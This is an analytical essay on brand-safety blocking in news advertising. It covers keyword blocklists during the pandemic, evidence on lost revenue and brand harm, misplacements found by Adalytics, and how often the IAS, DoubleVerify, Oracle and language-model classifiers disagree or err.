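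Some keyword blocklists have become longer. *Audiences turn to trusted journalism, but advertisers continue to block news*, in New Digital Age, reports that a publisher showed Newsworks, the marketing body for British newspapers, a list in use with more than 34,000 words in 22 languages. Digiday reported that DoubleVerify has said it will let advertisers limit keyword blocking to pages it has not yet classified, which should make long lists less harmful. CHEQ's 2019 test does not represent either situation very well.

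Hearst's figure also concerns the newer tools. The publisher said in 2026 that "certain suitability and brand safety providers" had misclassified 38% of its newspapers' impressions, according to Digiday's *Hearst rethinks brand safety to unlock news ad yield*. Hearst produced the figure with Mobian, a rival vendor it was adopting as its preferred provider, and the two companies named no provider and gave no method. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, had earlier co-founded Moat, which marked most of the Economist's obituaries as unsafe. The figure at least counts impressions rather than pages, but it still measures how they were labeled, not how many ads were blocked, and a competitor judged which labels were wrong.

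### When everything was about the coronavirus

A keyword list works fairly well if its words are rare and mostly appear on pages that advertisers want to avoid. In early 2020, "coronavirus" stopped meeting either condition within weeks. It was the eighth most common word on blocklists for news publishers in January and the second in February, behind "Trump", according to IAS data in Digiday's *Coronavirus climbs up keyword block lists, squeezing news publishers’ programmatic revenues*. By the middle of March, more than 3,000 of IAS's advertisers were blocking it. That spring, Comscore estimated that 22% to 30% of all ad impressions were appearing in content related to the virus, Beet.TV reported. Advertisers can tell very little about a page from a word that common. CHEQ gave the example of a USA Today list of Tom Hanks' best feel-good roles, which mentioned that he had caught the virus.

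BuzzFeed News' *Coronavirus Ad Blocking Is Starving Some News Sites Of Revenue* has the best data on what an advertiser did. A source gave the outlet internal records for one division of a Fortune 50 company, which spent about $3 million a month on advertising. IAS blocked 3% of the ads the division tried to place on the New York Times' site in January, 6% in February and 36% in the first three weeks of March. The March rate was 45% at the Washington Post and 70% at Canada's Global News. Across more than 100 news sites in 14 countries, IAS blocked the division's ads more than 35 million times that month.

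These are blocked ads rather than labels, so they are evidence that an advertiser acted. But they come from a single advertiser, and the blocks happened after it had tried to place the ads, so some publishers may have been paid anyway. BuzzFeed News lost 56% of the division's attempted ads in March, but its spokesman said the company wasn't seeing "a dip in programmatic revenue overall". He had some reason to sound calm, as the company had just announced pay cuts, but he may well have been right, because readership was rising sharply and other advertisers could buy the slots.

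Several estimates of the cost ignore this possibility. CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2020) forecast that American news sites would lose $1.3 billion between February and June. CHEQ assumed that stories about the virus made up a third of page views, that keyword lists governed 80% of the ads on those stories, and that none of those ads earned anything. It also said that its own software classified about 60% of the blocked stories as safe for most advertisers, but it didn't reduce its forecast to match, so the $1.3 billion includes losses on pages that its software would also have blocked. Oracle, which sold a competing product, put the safe share at 76% in *Brand safety, suitability, and responsible media* (2022).

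An ad count from IAS allows a rough check of CHEQ's $1.3 billion total. By May, IAS had counted more than 1.3 billion ads kept off pages containing "coronavirus", according to a New York Times article whose text News Sniffer tracked. For those ads to be worth $1.3 billion, each would have to cost a dollar, or $1,000 per thousand. *The Untapped Advantage* (2026), a white paper by Freestar, which sells ad space for news publishers, lists prices of up to $11.98 per thousand on premium news sites. At that price, the ads IAS counted would have been worth about $16 million. IAS is only one vendor, its count may leave out auctions that buyers skipped, and prices have changed since 2020. But reaching CHEQ's total at that price would require over 80 times as many lost ads as IAS counted, and publishers must have sold some of the slots to other advertisers.

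In an open letter in April 2020, British publishers forecast that they would lose £50 million if the pandemic lasted another three months. The Independent both signed the letter and reported on it. The publishers were asking for money at the time, so their forecast deserves about as much trust as CHEQ's. The Culture Secretary, Oliver Dowden, later wrote to advertisers, agencies and technology platforms to ask them to stop blocking stories about the virus, according to the News Media Association's *Culture Secretary Writes To Advertisers Over Keyword Blocking*.

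Some advertisers did stop blocking the word "coronavirus". Google, which had also blocked it, reported in *How we’re supporting the news with our marketing* that removing the block led to a 25% increase in the placement of its ads on news content. This is closer to an experiment than anything CHEQ did, since one advertiser changed one setting and measured the result. But Google had also promised in March to spend more than $100 million with news organisations by the end of the year, and that alone would have put more of its ads on news pages. Digiday reported that one news publisher made 200,000 impressions a day available by lifting a blocklist from its home page, though again these were not necessarily sold.

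### What happened to revenue

No published study appears to give a causal estimate of how much revenue blocking has cost news publishers. The closest figure is from Vice, which told Ad Age in June 2020 that ad prices on its coverage of the protests after George Floyd's death were 57% below those on its other news, according to Search Engine Land. (The match with CHEQ's 57% is a coincidence.) Some advertisers were blocking Floyd's name, which very likely pushed prices down. But a rush of readers to one subject also creates a glut of ad slots there, which could have lowered prices too.

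Freestar's white paper, by contrast, reports that the 30 biggest advertisers on its network pay 26% more per impression on news than their own average across the network, and that advertisers that buy no news account for 0.15% of impressions. These figures are evidence against the idea that large advertisers have abandoned news, but they are little help in measuring blocking. An advertiser that rejects half the news articles still counts as a buyer if it buys some of the rest, and the average price includes only the ads that ran. Freestar also argues that fear has kept the price of news low. That seems at odds with the 26% premium, though both could be true if news would otherwise cost even more.

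None of the loss estimates accounts for how blocking affects ad prices on a publisher's other pages. An advertiser that rejects the earthquake report may spend the money on the same newspaper's football pages instead, which helps push up prices there. Hearst and Mobian estimate that correcting the labels on Hearst's inventory could lower the price of a thousand impressions by up to 27%, because buyers would no longer crowd onto the pages rated safe. They present this as good news for advertisers, but Hearst would be selling more ads at lower prices, so it would gain less than if prices stayed the same.

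The closest causal evidence concerns a different change. Ada, Abou Nabout and Feit (2020), in *Context information increases revenue in ad auctions*, examined a private European exchange that had told bidders nothing about where an ad would appear, then began to disclose the part of the site, such as a newspaper's business section. The exchange had worried that buyers would pick out the best sites and leave the rest unsold. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a comparison group. Average revenue per impression rose on nearly all sites and overall, but not on sites that had few buyers to begin with. Slightly fewer buyers won impressions at each site, but the winners tended to bid more.

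A page can lose some bidders and still earn more if enough advertisers who value it remain to compete. This works when advertisers want different things. In a simulation by Ada and colleagues where all the bidders preferred the same site, disclosure raised prices there and lowered them on the other. Shared keyword lists probably make the market more like that simulation, because thousands of advertisers avoid the same pages at once, as they did with "coronavirus" in March 2020.

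## Did the blocking protect advertisers?

In 2024 the head of global media at a multinational company asked Adalytics to check where the company's ads were running. The company's agency, DSP and verification vendor had all told it its campaigns were 100% brand safe. The company was paying for a filter before the auction, a blocking script after it, and keyword blocking. Adalytics found the company's ads on pages with pornographic titles.

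A few ads beside unsuitable content don't show that the tools failed overall, and those ads may not do much damage. If readers don't care what surrounds an ad, even perfect blocking protects the advertiser from very little.

### Ads beside slurs

Adalytics searched for similar pages, mostly on Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans of games and films. Some pages had racial slurs as titles, and one title called for the lynching of Black people. Marketers from several large brands confirmed that they would consider the pages unsafe. Adalytics saw ads from hundreds of brands on such pages. The code of some ads contained billing references such as "charge-maxDoubleVerifyBrandSafety", which suggests that the buyer was paying for protection. An ad for Post, the cereal maker, referred to an IAS keyword blocklist but appeared on a page whose title was an obscene insult.

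The ratings are stronger evidence than the ads. Fandom's pages, like many news pages, request a rating from IAS before the auction, and IAS grades the page in what appear to be seven categories of risk.

| Page | Rating that IAS returned |
|---|---|
| Fan page with a racial slur as its title, in decorative letters | Very low in all seven categories |
| Fan page with a slur in its title, in ordinary letters | Very low in all seven categories |
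| Page with another explicit title | High for adult content, medium for offensive language |
| CNN article on a Blue Origin space capsule | High for adult content |
| Reuters article on an antitrust case against Apple | Medium for hate speech |
| Article on pumpkin spice lattes | Medium for alcohol |
| Washington Post front page | Medium for violence, at least once in ten of twelve months |

The Washington Post's rating is defensible, because a front page usually has some violence on it and GARM's grid puts breaking news about death in the medium tier. The adult rating for the space capsule is much harder to defend.

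The requests that Adalytics inspected gave IAS the full page address, so the "very low" ratings can't be explained by missing addresses, which cause many failures in automated auctions. IAS may never have read some of the pages. Fandom told Digiday that the examples it had seen came from "old, extremely low trafficked wikis" that its own moderation systems had missed, and software that returned "very low" for an unread page would produce these results. This is a guess, and a few of the other explicit pages got a mixture of "low" and "very low", which looks more like real scoring. Either way, an advertiser relying on the rating would have been reassured for no good reason.

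DoubleVerify told Digiday that the results were "entirely manufactured" and that the researcher had "arbitrarily searched for racist terms" (*New Adalytics report raises new questions about use of AI systems for brand safety*). It also objected that Adalytics had left out the advertisers' settings. For example, an advertiser can put a publisher on an exception list, which overrides the content categories. An agency that exempted Fandom for all its clients could cause many bad placements at once, though Adalytics saw ads from several of the big agency groups. DoubleVerify added that it had correctly classified all the pages shared with it. If so, the settings explain its clients' bad placements, but not the ratings from IAS, which don't depend on any advertiser's settings. IAS declined to comment until it had seen the full report.

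Adalytics explicitly did not claim to measure how often the tools fail, so the complaint that it searched for racist terms is not a good one. Calculating the under-blocking rate requires knowing how many bad pages the tools kept ads away from, and those pages have no misplaced ad to photograph. If there are 100,000 vile pages and the software catches 99.9% of them, a determined researcher can still find 100 failures. The researcher might also stop after collecting 100 if the software caught nothing. Adalytics also couldn't tell whether advertisers were later refunded.

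Fandom's figure is not a reliable rate either. Fandom said that less than 0.08% of its content had been flagged as inappropriate, mostly by mistake, but that figure excludes the pages in question because its systems had failed to flag them.

Some of the failures in these examples were among the easiest to prevent. Checking each page's address against a short list of slurs would have stopped many of these ads. Several buyers told Adalytics that they couldn't look for such failures themselves because their vendors reported by site, not by page.

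### Ads on a site that hosted illegal images

In a worse case, Adalytics came across suspected child sexual abuse material on a free image-sharing site while studying another subject, and reported it to law enforcement. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed issuing takedown notices for two items, according to Marketing Brew's *Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report finds ads next to explicit content* (2025). Marketing Brew also notes that Adalytics sells its own ad-tech services.

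Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website that hosts Child Sexual Abuse Material?* (2025) reported that the site had been known to host some child sexual abuse material since at least 2021, and that many major advertisers' ads had run there. Some of the ads seemed to include code from IAS or DoubleVerify. By January 2025, Google's main ad systems did not appear to be placing ads on the site, at least in Adalytics' sample, so avoiding it was evidently possible.

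US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the companies. Their letter to Integral Ad Science (IAS), published by Blackburn's office, asked how much revenue it had earned from measuring or monitoring ads on websites known to host such material. The question was fair, because a vendor may earn a fee for monitoring an ad it should have blocked. IAS replied in *IAS unwavering commitment to foster a safe digital advertising ecosystem* that it took its mission "extremely seriously" and had responded to the senators.

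AdExchanger's *Lawmakers demand answers from ad tech vendors allegedly monetizing CSAM* quotes a more specific answer from DoubleVerify. The company said its customers had bought very few ads on the site and the "vast majority" had appeared beside neutral content, largely because of filters applied before the auction. Both claims may be true, but they address what a viewer sees next to the ad. Most advertisers' main objection would surely be that they had helped to fund the site, and an ad beside a holiday photo funds it just as much. Even accurate ratings of individual pages can't solve this problem, so the advertiser needs a decision about the whole site.

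DoubleVerify then introduced AI-driven technology for closer monitoring, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring After Report Cites Tech For Not Doing Its Job*. Like the Fandom case, this one can't be used to calculate a rate.

### Does the surrounding content hurt a brand?

Grewal, Vana and Stephen ran the most direct test of whether grim content harms a brand as much as offensive content (*Brands in Unsafe Places*, 2025). They divided 327 participants into three groups and used a real ad that Nissan had made with Disney. One group saw a screenshot of the ad playing in the middle of a video by David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, where it had run in 2018. A second group saw it in a somber video about racism in medicine and the deaths of mothers, and a third saw only the ad. Nissan's average rating on a seven-point scale was 3.80 with Duke's video, 4.47 with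 the somber one and 4.49 with the ad alone.

Both videos put people in a worse mood, but only Duke's reduced their trust in Nissan. The researchers think people treat the placement as a clue to what the company stands for. If so, an ad beside a newspaper's report of a massacre should do the company little harm, because readers wouldn't take the ad as a sign that it approves of the killing.

That would be good news for publishers, but it rests on a single somber video. If the three groups were about the same size, the results don't rule out that the video lowered Nissan's score by about a third of a point, half as much as Duke's did.

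The same researchers found that people who only read about Nissan's ad on Duke's video rated the company about as badly as people who saw the screenshot. This supports the advertisers' fear of reporters, because a misplaced ad that few people saw can still hurt a company if many people read about it.

Even the incidents that made the news hardly look like disasters for the brands involved. Grewal and colleagues also collected 6.7 million tweets about 86 brands from the week before and the week after a publicized incident. On a scale from –1 to +1, average sentiment fell by 0.003 when they compared three days on each side, and by at most 0.011 over any window. With millions of tweets, even changes this small are statistically significant, and the researchers ask readers to look at the direction and not the size. The average does hide some real anger, because most tweets that mention a brand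 have nothing to do with its ad placements.

### Harm from milder content

Other experiments found harm from content that few people would call offensive. Grewal and colleagues tested an ad next to a post about the health effects of vaping, and another next to a post about recent antisemitic behavior in the United States. Both posts lowered ratings. The researchers classed them as unsafe because the industry's categories cover those subjects. Yet earlier in the paper they argue that an ad beside a scientific post on the dangers of smoking should suffer less than one beside a post glorifying smoking, though they never tested that pair.

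Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami used even milder material, according to Marketing Dive. They showed 311 people a news story about children, interrupted by a 15-second McDonald's ad. The children either had a friendly encounter with a police officer or got poor service from a dentist. Viewers of the dentist story gave McDonald's lower scores for loyalty and brand equity and would pay less for its food. In its summary *Is Your Brand Protected?* (2023), the Advertising Research Foundation said the study validated advertisers' worries about appearing beside content such as hate speech and terrorism, although participants saw neither. The study also had no neutral story for comparison, so the difference may have come as much from the officer story raising McDonald's scores as from the dentist story lowering them. The antisemitism experiment has a similar weakness, because its comparison was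 a post about Hanukkah.

Lee, Kim and Lim (2021), in *Spillover Effects of Brand Safety Violations in Social Media*, tested offensive content in two experiments. People who saw an ad beside such content blamed the brand, felt worse and were more willing to criticize the brand to others, but only when they found the ad intrusive. Grewal and colleagues also found harm in their experiments, but blame did not explain it, so the researchers disagree about how the harm arises.

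The largest effects come from *The Brand Safety Effect* (2018), by Magna, IPG Media Lab and CHEQ, a company that sold protection against unsafe placement. The study reported that unsafe placement halved purchase intent, but it grouped generally unsafe content with content that only clashed with the particular brand, so the result is hard to apply to either.

### When the ad comes first

In *Brand safety*, Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018) found no loss to advertisers, even from extremist material. In laboratories in Chicago and Austin, they showed 200 people eight short videos each, with a seven-second ad before every video. Two videos were neutral, two violent, two sexual and two about Islamic State. One of the videos about Islamic State was a clip from CNN or Al Jazeera, and the other was an Islamic State video that YouTube had removed, although it contained no graphic violence.

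The researchers measured liking for the ad, attitude to the brand, purchase intention and three kinds of memory for the ad. None differed significantly between the types of video. Purchase intention came closest to a significant difference (*p* = 0.07), but it was slightly higher with extremist videos (37.9%) than with neutral ones. It was lowest with violent videos, at 33.5%.

The order probably matters a good deal. A viewer who sees the ad first doesn't know what is coming, and Bellman and colleagues cite earlier television experiments in which violence and sex reduced memory for ads shown during the program. The questionnaire also came after all eight videos, so to hold the Islamic State clip against a brand of bottled water, someone would have had to remember which ad preceded it. People who see one screenshot and immediately rate one company, as in the Nissan experiment, will almost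 certainly notice the connection, and some will guess what the researchers are testing. Real viewers are probably somewhere in between. Bellman and colleagues admit that they might not have detected harm to ads shown mid-program either, since they didn't test any.

### Stagwell's surveys

The largest samples come from Stagwell (2024), a marketing company whose research firm, HarrisX, surveyed 49,990 American adults. Each saw one real ad beside one real news article, assigned at random and with the publisher's name removed, then answered eight questions about the brand. Ads beside articles on politics, inflation and crime did as well as ads beside business, entertainment and sports. MediaPost's *Stagwell Study Finds Current Brand Safety Standards Are Unnecessarily Broad* reports that purchase intent among Gen Z respondents was 65% beside the Middle East conflict, 66% beside inflation and 67%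 beside crime.

Stagwell gives a margin of error of 4.38 percentage points for each pairing of ad and article, which implies about 500 people per pairing, too few to rule out a moderate penalty for a particular brand beside a particular story. The margin for each article, with all the ads pooled, is 1.32 points, so a comparison of two articles should reveal an average penalty of more than about two points. This is a much tighter limit than the Nissan experiment provides.

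The survey has the same gap as the laboratory study, though. Stagwell used only real news articles from its media partners. Without an offensive page for comparison, it couldn't show that an online survey can detect harm from a single glance. Stagwell also has a commercial interest in the answer. In 2025 it launched a marketplace for news advertising, according to MediaPost's *Stagwell Unveils News-Focused Private Marketplace*. Stagwell's own repeat surveys had the same result, including one of 22,116 British adults reported in its *U.S. and U.K. respondents agree brands can and should safely advertise alongside quality news* (2024). Both Stagwell's finding of no harm and the enormous harm found by a seller of protection are roughly what one would have predicted from each company's commercial interests.

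### Offensive content and grim news

These findings would be consistent if offensive content harms brands and grim but legitimate news doesn't. The table lists the main results, starting with the most offensive content.

| Content around the ad | Advertiser | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Duke's video | Nissan | The ad alone | Rating 0.69 points lower |
| Islamic State videos and news about the group, after the ad | Eight brands | Sitcoms, babies and animals | No significant loss |
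| Post on antisemitic behavior | AT&T | Post on Hanukkah | Rating 0.90 points lower |
| Post on the health effects of vaping | Fictional clothing company | No post | Rating 0.47 points lower |
| Video on medical racism and maternal deaths | Nissan | The ad alone | No significant loss |
| News story about a bad dentist | McDonald's | News story about a friendly police officer | Lower loyalty, brand equity and willingness to pay |
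| Articles on politics, inflation and crime | Familiar brands | Articles on business, entertainment and sports | No difference found |

The distinction explains the Nissan results and fits Stagwell's, but it can't explain why McDonald's was harmed in the dentist experiment or why the Islamic State videos harmed no advertisers. The order of ad and video probably explains the Islamic State result, and the use of cheerful content for comparison probably explains some of the harm in the dentist and AT&T experiments. The vaping result is harder to dismiss because its comparison condition had no post. But the clothing company was invented, so participants had nothing else to judge it by, and an ad in a Facebook feed may seem more closely tied to the post above it than a newspaper ad does to an article on the same page.

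The fit between an ad and the content beside it also matters. In another experiment, Grewal and colleagues put an ad for a fictional fast-food chain over a video about marijuana. The video lowered ratings when the chain presented itself as family-friendly, but not when it promised to satisfy "Midnight Munchies". An advertiser may therefore have good reasons to avoid some harmless pages, as the airline did with plane crashes, without needing to avoid news in general.

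On present evidence, appearing beside ordinary news articles probably does a familiar brand little or no harm, while appearing beside openly hateful content probably does some harm when people notice the connection. None of these experiments tracked what people bought. I would change my mind if a study with a neutral comparison found that ordinary news articles harmed well-known brands.

### A poor trade

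With the ratings that Adalytics collected, no usable threshold would have kept ads off the pages with slurs. Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more bad pages and more good ones, so some over-blocking might be reasonable if it meant fewer misses. But to avoid the pages with slurs, an advertiser would have had to refuse pages rated "very low" in every category, which would have left nothing to buy. Refusing medium risk for violence would have excluded the Washington Post's front page in many months and still allowed ads on the pages with slurs.

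Forrester's *The Brand Safety Industry Is [Redacted]* describes the same two errors. Brand-safety software marked TIME's Person of the Year article about Taylor Swift as unsafe because it contained the word "feminism", while the same vendors let ads run beside content too disturbing for Forrester to describe.

The tools surely stopped some bad placements. IAS rated one of the explicit pages as high risk, and even a crude filter should do better than none. But advertisers that blocked hard news in bulk gave up a lot of readers to avoid a harm that may well be close to zero, and they still had the kind of misses that newspapers are most likely to report. The vendors are best placed to show how many bad placements the tools prevented, but buyers told Digiday that they had asked how many pages the vendors' accuracy figures were based on and had not received adequate answers.

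## Why do the classifiers misread context?

IAS rated an article about an update to Samsung's Galaxy phones as high risk for drugs. Smith and colleagues found the rating while comparing those of DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle. They read the article and could see no reason for it. A context error occurs when a classifier gives a wrong verdict because it misses what a word, topic or page means in its setting. Most are easier to explain than this one. Sometimes the software misreads the text. Quite often, more careful reading wouldn't have helped, because either a fact was missing or nobody had decided what the right verdict was.

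### Words with a second meaning

An article on breast cancer research repeats the word "breast", and an adult-content filter can react to the word alone. Smith and colleagues call this a typical mistake of keyword lists, like blocking a football report because it contains "shoot".

Tools that rate the whole page sometimes make such mistakes too, although they are meant to avoid them. Adalytics found that Oracle's Moat had filed a Reuters report on the most popular Super Bowl ads under guns and weapons, and another Reuters story, "CBS beats Wall Street estimates for quarterly revenue", under crime. The verb "beats" may have caused the second error, though only Oracle could confirm that.

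### Reporting a harm and promoting it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that cats scratch uses the word "cats", while someone who says that "cats" has four letters only mentions it. A reporter who quotes a racist's slogan mentions it without using it, but the reporter's article contains the same words as the racist's own page.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it. They took pairs of statements, one spreading hate speech or misinformation and the other replying to it, often in some of the same words. GPT-4 wrongly classified 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation as using the harmful language. When asked only whether a reply was itself hateful,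 it was wrong about 9% of the time.

GPT-4 seemed to make more mistakes when replies contained quotation marks. It mistook 25% of those replies for misinformation, compared with 10% of the others, although only about 20 replies contained quotation marks. It made fewer mistakes when the writer condemned the false claim in strong terms, such as "lies" or "fake news". Both results are discouraging for newspapers, because reporters quote people constantly and usually avoid such strong language.

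Brand-safety labels have a similar weakness. Oracle's Grapeshot marked a third of Tiffany Hsu's articles as unsafe when she covered advertising and the media for the New York Times. Adalytics found that many had labels for hate speech, terrorism or adult content, though she was surely reporting on such material rather than producing it.

In 11 of its categories, IAS can label medium-risk content as news, entertainment or video games, so an advertiser can refuse to appear beside a terrorist plot in a game but still accept a report of a real one. Oracle's labels recorded only that the subject was present.

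### Names for groups of people

Some classifiers treat the name of a group as a risk in itself. Bishop (2021), in *Influencer management tools*, examined Peg, a British tool that helped marketers choose influencers, after getting full access to it for a month in 2019. Peg gave each influencer a Family Friendly score that depended on the "Naughty Words" in the titles, tags and speech of their videos. It graded these words green, orange or red. "Queer" was a green word, and Smith and colleagues' summary of her study adds "gay". "Vagina" was orange, the same grade as "whore".

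Peg therefore flagged a YouTube series by Tyler Oakley called "Stories of Queer Resilience". Among others, it featured the Olympic skier Gus Kenworthy, the face of Head & Shoulders, so at least one very large brand was comfortable with him. Green was the mildest grade, and Bishop gives no figure for any income lost because of it. She argues that small differences in score can affect income in such a crowded market. This is plausible because marketers used the scores to search for people to hire.

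Language models can have the same problem. GPT-4 wrongly labelled 12% of the replies to statements against Jewish people as hateful, but only 1% of the replies to statements against women. Oracle, one of the vendors, rated a New Yorker article about Black identity as crime. Smith and colleagues had too few articles of that kind to say whether this was part of a pattern. If it was, publications that serve Black readers would be among those losing ad revenue. Christopher Kenna of Brand Advance made the same point about blocklists in VideoWeek (2021), saying they stop advertisers' money from reaching Black-owned media.

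### The same words from someone else

Peg counted slurs regardless of who was speaking. Bishop found that it gave the same Family Friendly score, 3, to KSI, a Black British YouTuber, and PewDiePie, who is white. In a comic music video by KSI, his mother raps a line containing the n-word. PewDiePie had used the word on his channel, along with another racist slur.

A description of a terrorist group's methods could come from a war correspondent or a supporter, and the publisher's name is often the quickest way to tell which. Rukmini Callimachi and Thomas Gibbons-Neff covered war zones for the New York Times, and Grapeshot marked more than 90% of their articles there as unsafe. Advertisers can override such labels with an exception list, but most probably won't add every good newspaper to it.

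A vendor may also give too much weight to who published an article. IAS flagged every Daily Mail article in Smith and colleagues' sample. The Mail publishes plenty of crime, but also sport and celebrity photos, so this looks more like a site-wide rule than a judgment of each article, though that is a guess because the study doesn't explain it.

### Text that the software never read

For 74 articles in Smith and colleagues' study, Oracle's rating was still "waiting" when the researchers collected it.

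A stored rating can also be older than the current version of an article. One article about the explosions of Hezbollah's pagers reported nine dead and 2,750 injured, but DoubleVerify didn't flag it for death or injury. If DoubleVerify rated an early version, published before anyone knew the toll, the rating may have been reasonable at the time. But the software may just as well have misread the final version.

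### Categories without clear edges

IAS rates pages separately for "Adult" content and "Sexual Content", and one would expect the two ratings to be similar. Smith and colleagues found 179 articles that IAS had assessed for both categories and flagged for at least one. It flagged 155 of them for one category and rated them safe for the other.

Some of these contradictions are plain mistakes, such as the medium adult rating IAS gave to an article about plans for a highway in Arizona. Others are harder to judge. Twelve articles discussed rape, sexual assault or sex trafficking, and IAS rated each one safe in one category and at least medium risk in the other. A report of a rape trial is about sex in one sense but is not pornography, so without a definition of adult content, it could reasonably be counted or left out.

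IAS also has one category for "Drugs" and another for "Illegal and Recreational Drugs", and flagged only one of the two on 44 of 46 articles. DoubleVerify has a general flag for severe content. It raised this flag when an article was high risk for alcohol or profanity, but not for any of the seven articles that were high risk for adult content.

Peg tried to detect scandals by scoring influencers on how consistently their audiences liked their videos. Even an accurate count of the votes could miss a scandal that an influencer's audience didn't mind. PewDiePie scored 9 out of 10 despite wide press coverage of his antisemitic language, because his viewers didn't mind it. The only video that put him in Peg's "Backlash Zone" was about why he disliked Marvel movies.

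### Three vendors on the same articles

IAS can contradict itself, so it's not surprising that vendors also contradict each other. To measure how often, Smith and colleagues visited the 250 most popular domains on a list of 5,397 news domains and kept those whose pages showed a vendor's ratings. A partner publisher supplied four more sites. After excluding some sites that weren't in English or were entirely paywalled, they had 51 domains. They tried to collect about 100 recent articles from most of these, and obtained ratings for 3,219 articles in total.

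At least one vendor flagged 44% of these articles. The share was 52% on general news sites and 33% on specialist ones, such as business or technology titles. IAS flagged 54% of the articles it rated, DoubleVerify just over a third and Oracle 22%, but the three vendors mostly rated different articles.

Only 672 articles had ratings from more than one vendor. The vendors disagreed on 23% of the 583 articles with two ratings and on 42% of the 89 with three.

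Even these figures are rather kind to the vendors, because two raters who call most articles safe will often agree by luck. If each flagged a fifth of articles at random, they would agree on 68% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. With *D*<sub>o</sub> as the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> as the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

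IAS and DoubleVerify disagreed on 37% of the articles that both rated. Their alpha of 0.19 implies that they would have disagreed on about 46% by chance, so their agreement was only a little better than chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 and accept 0.67 only for tentative conclusions.

| Vendors | Articles | Share with disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 249 | 14% | 0.53 |
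| Oracle and IAS | 329 | 30% | 0.42 |
| IAS and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37% | 0.19 |
| All three | 89 | 42% | 0.35 |

The article counts in the first two rows leave out the 89 articles with three ratings, which the alphas seem to include.

Part of the disagreement comes from the way the researchers built the comparison. Oracle and DoubleVerify give each article an overall verdict, but IAS usually doesn't. The researchers therefore counted an article as unsafe if IAS had raised any flag, even a low risk in one of its 29 categories. DoubleVerify has 17 categories and Oracle 10, so IAS had more chances to flag an article. On one Forbes article about crime, Oracle flagged crime, DoubleVerify flagged nothing and IAS reported a low risk of violence. The researchers counted this as IAS agreeing with Oracle, although many advertisers would accept a low risk. This counting rule can't explain all the disagreement,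 because on about 20 articles Oracle raised a flag and IAS raised none.

All 89 articles with three ratings came from forbes.com, as did the five others that both IAS and DoubleVerify rated, so the worst figures in the table describe a single business magazine. The sample also includes only publishers that chose to request ratings in a form outsiders could read.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also matched categories that at least two vendors shared, such as crime and terrorism. They counted only cases that at least one vendor had flagged, since otherwise pages unrelated to a category, such as recipes, would count as agreement. The vendors disagreed in 231 of 369 cases, or 63%. On hate speech, Oracle and IAS disagreed in 27 of 31 cases.

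The researchers call this estimate conservative because they counted a low rating and a high one as agreement. But they also counted a low rating and no flag as disagreement, which exaggerates the problem for an advertiser that accepts low risk. Such cases make up 39 of the 141 disagreements between IAS and Oracle. Without them, the rate would still be 58%.

### What disagreement proves

If one vendor rates an article as crime and another does not, and both mean the same thing by crime, one of them is wrong. This puts a minimum on their errors. Let *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub> be the error rates of vendors A and B, and *d* the share of articles on which they disagree. Each disagreement requires at least one error, so:

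*e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub> ≥ *d*

Oracle and IAS disagreed on 30% of the articles that only they had rated. If they were answering the same question, at least one of them was wrong on 15% or more of those articles.

The numbers don't show which vendor was wrong. Oracle could have made no mistakes while IAS was wrong 30% of the time, or the reverse. A majority vote with a third vendor can't settle this, because two vendors can make the same mistake, for instance if both react to the word "breast". Shared mistakes also count as agreement, so the true error rates could be much higher than the minimum.

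Smith and colleagues had no articles with verified labels, so they had to read articles and decide for themselves which vendor was wrong. They judged that IAS had misclassified the Samsung article and Oracle the one on Black identity, and concluded that every vendor was wrong in some cases.

The argument is weaker for the overall ratings because the vendors defined "unsafe" differently. If the term covers 29 subjects for IAS and 10 for Oracle, the two can disagree and both be right. The matched categories are more comparable, but even "hate speech" could include reports about hate speech for one vendor and not for another. The publisher can lose the bid whether the rating is wrong or only reflects a vendor's definition.

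### Do newer models read better?

*InSTA* (2025) used language models to screen out websites that were unsuitable for training AI agents. On 50 suitable and 50 unsuitable sites, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 97% of the time, while people without special training were right 75% of the time. Judging a whole site is probably easier than judging a news article, but this is clearly better than a keyword list could do.

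*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to a vendor's daily work. The researchers, who work for the brand-safety vendor Zefr, gave six models 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Professional reviewers had already labelled the videos for one of three risks: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; or children's content, which some advertisers have to avoid. The researchers scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its flags that were correct (precision) with the share of risky videos it caught (recall). The best models scored 0.91, and the human reviewers scored 0.98.

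A single score hides what kind of mistakes a model makes. For death, injury and military conflict, the category that matters most for news, the published precision and recall imply these error rates:

| Rater | Risky videos missed | Harmless videos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | about 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | about 19% |
| Human reviewers | 4% | about 2% |

A publisher would much prefer GPT-4o here, and a nervous advertiser would prefer Gemini. The human figures probably overstate how well the reviewers did, because a senior member of the same team decided whether they were right.

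Some of the models' mistakes closely resembled those of the older tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2 labelled a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, as drugs. All six models gave the same label to a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. The Gemini models classed adult content about "sex toys" as children's content, probably because of the word "toys". However, all six correctly filed a clip about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, under death and injury, which the first human reviewer had not done.

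Giving the models more input also helped. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.79 on death and injury with only the text and transcript, and 0.91 when it could also process the video. In 8% of the risky videos in that category, the risk was visible only in the pictures.

These models are all from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would very probably understand what a lawn care company sells. They would also cost far less than human reviewers. Labelling the whole set cost $974 with the reviewers and $28 with the smaller of the two best Gemini models.

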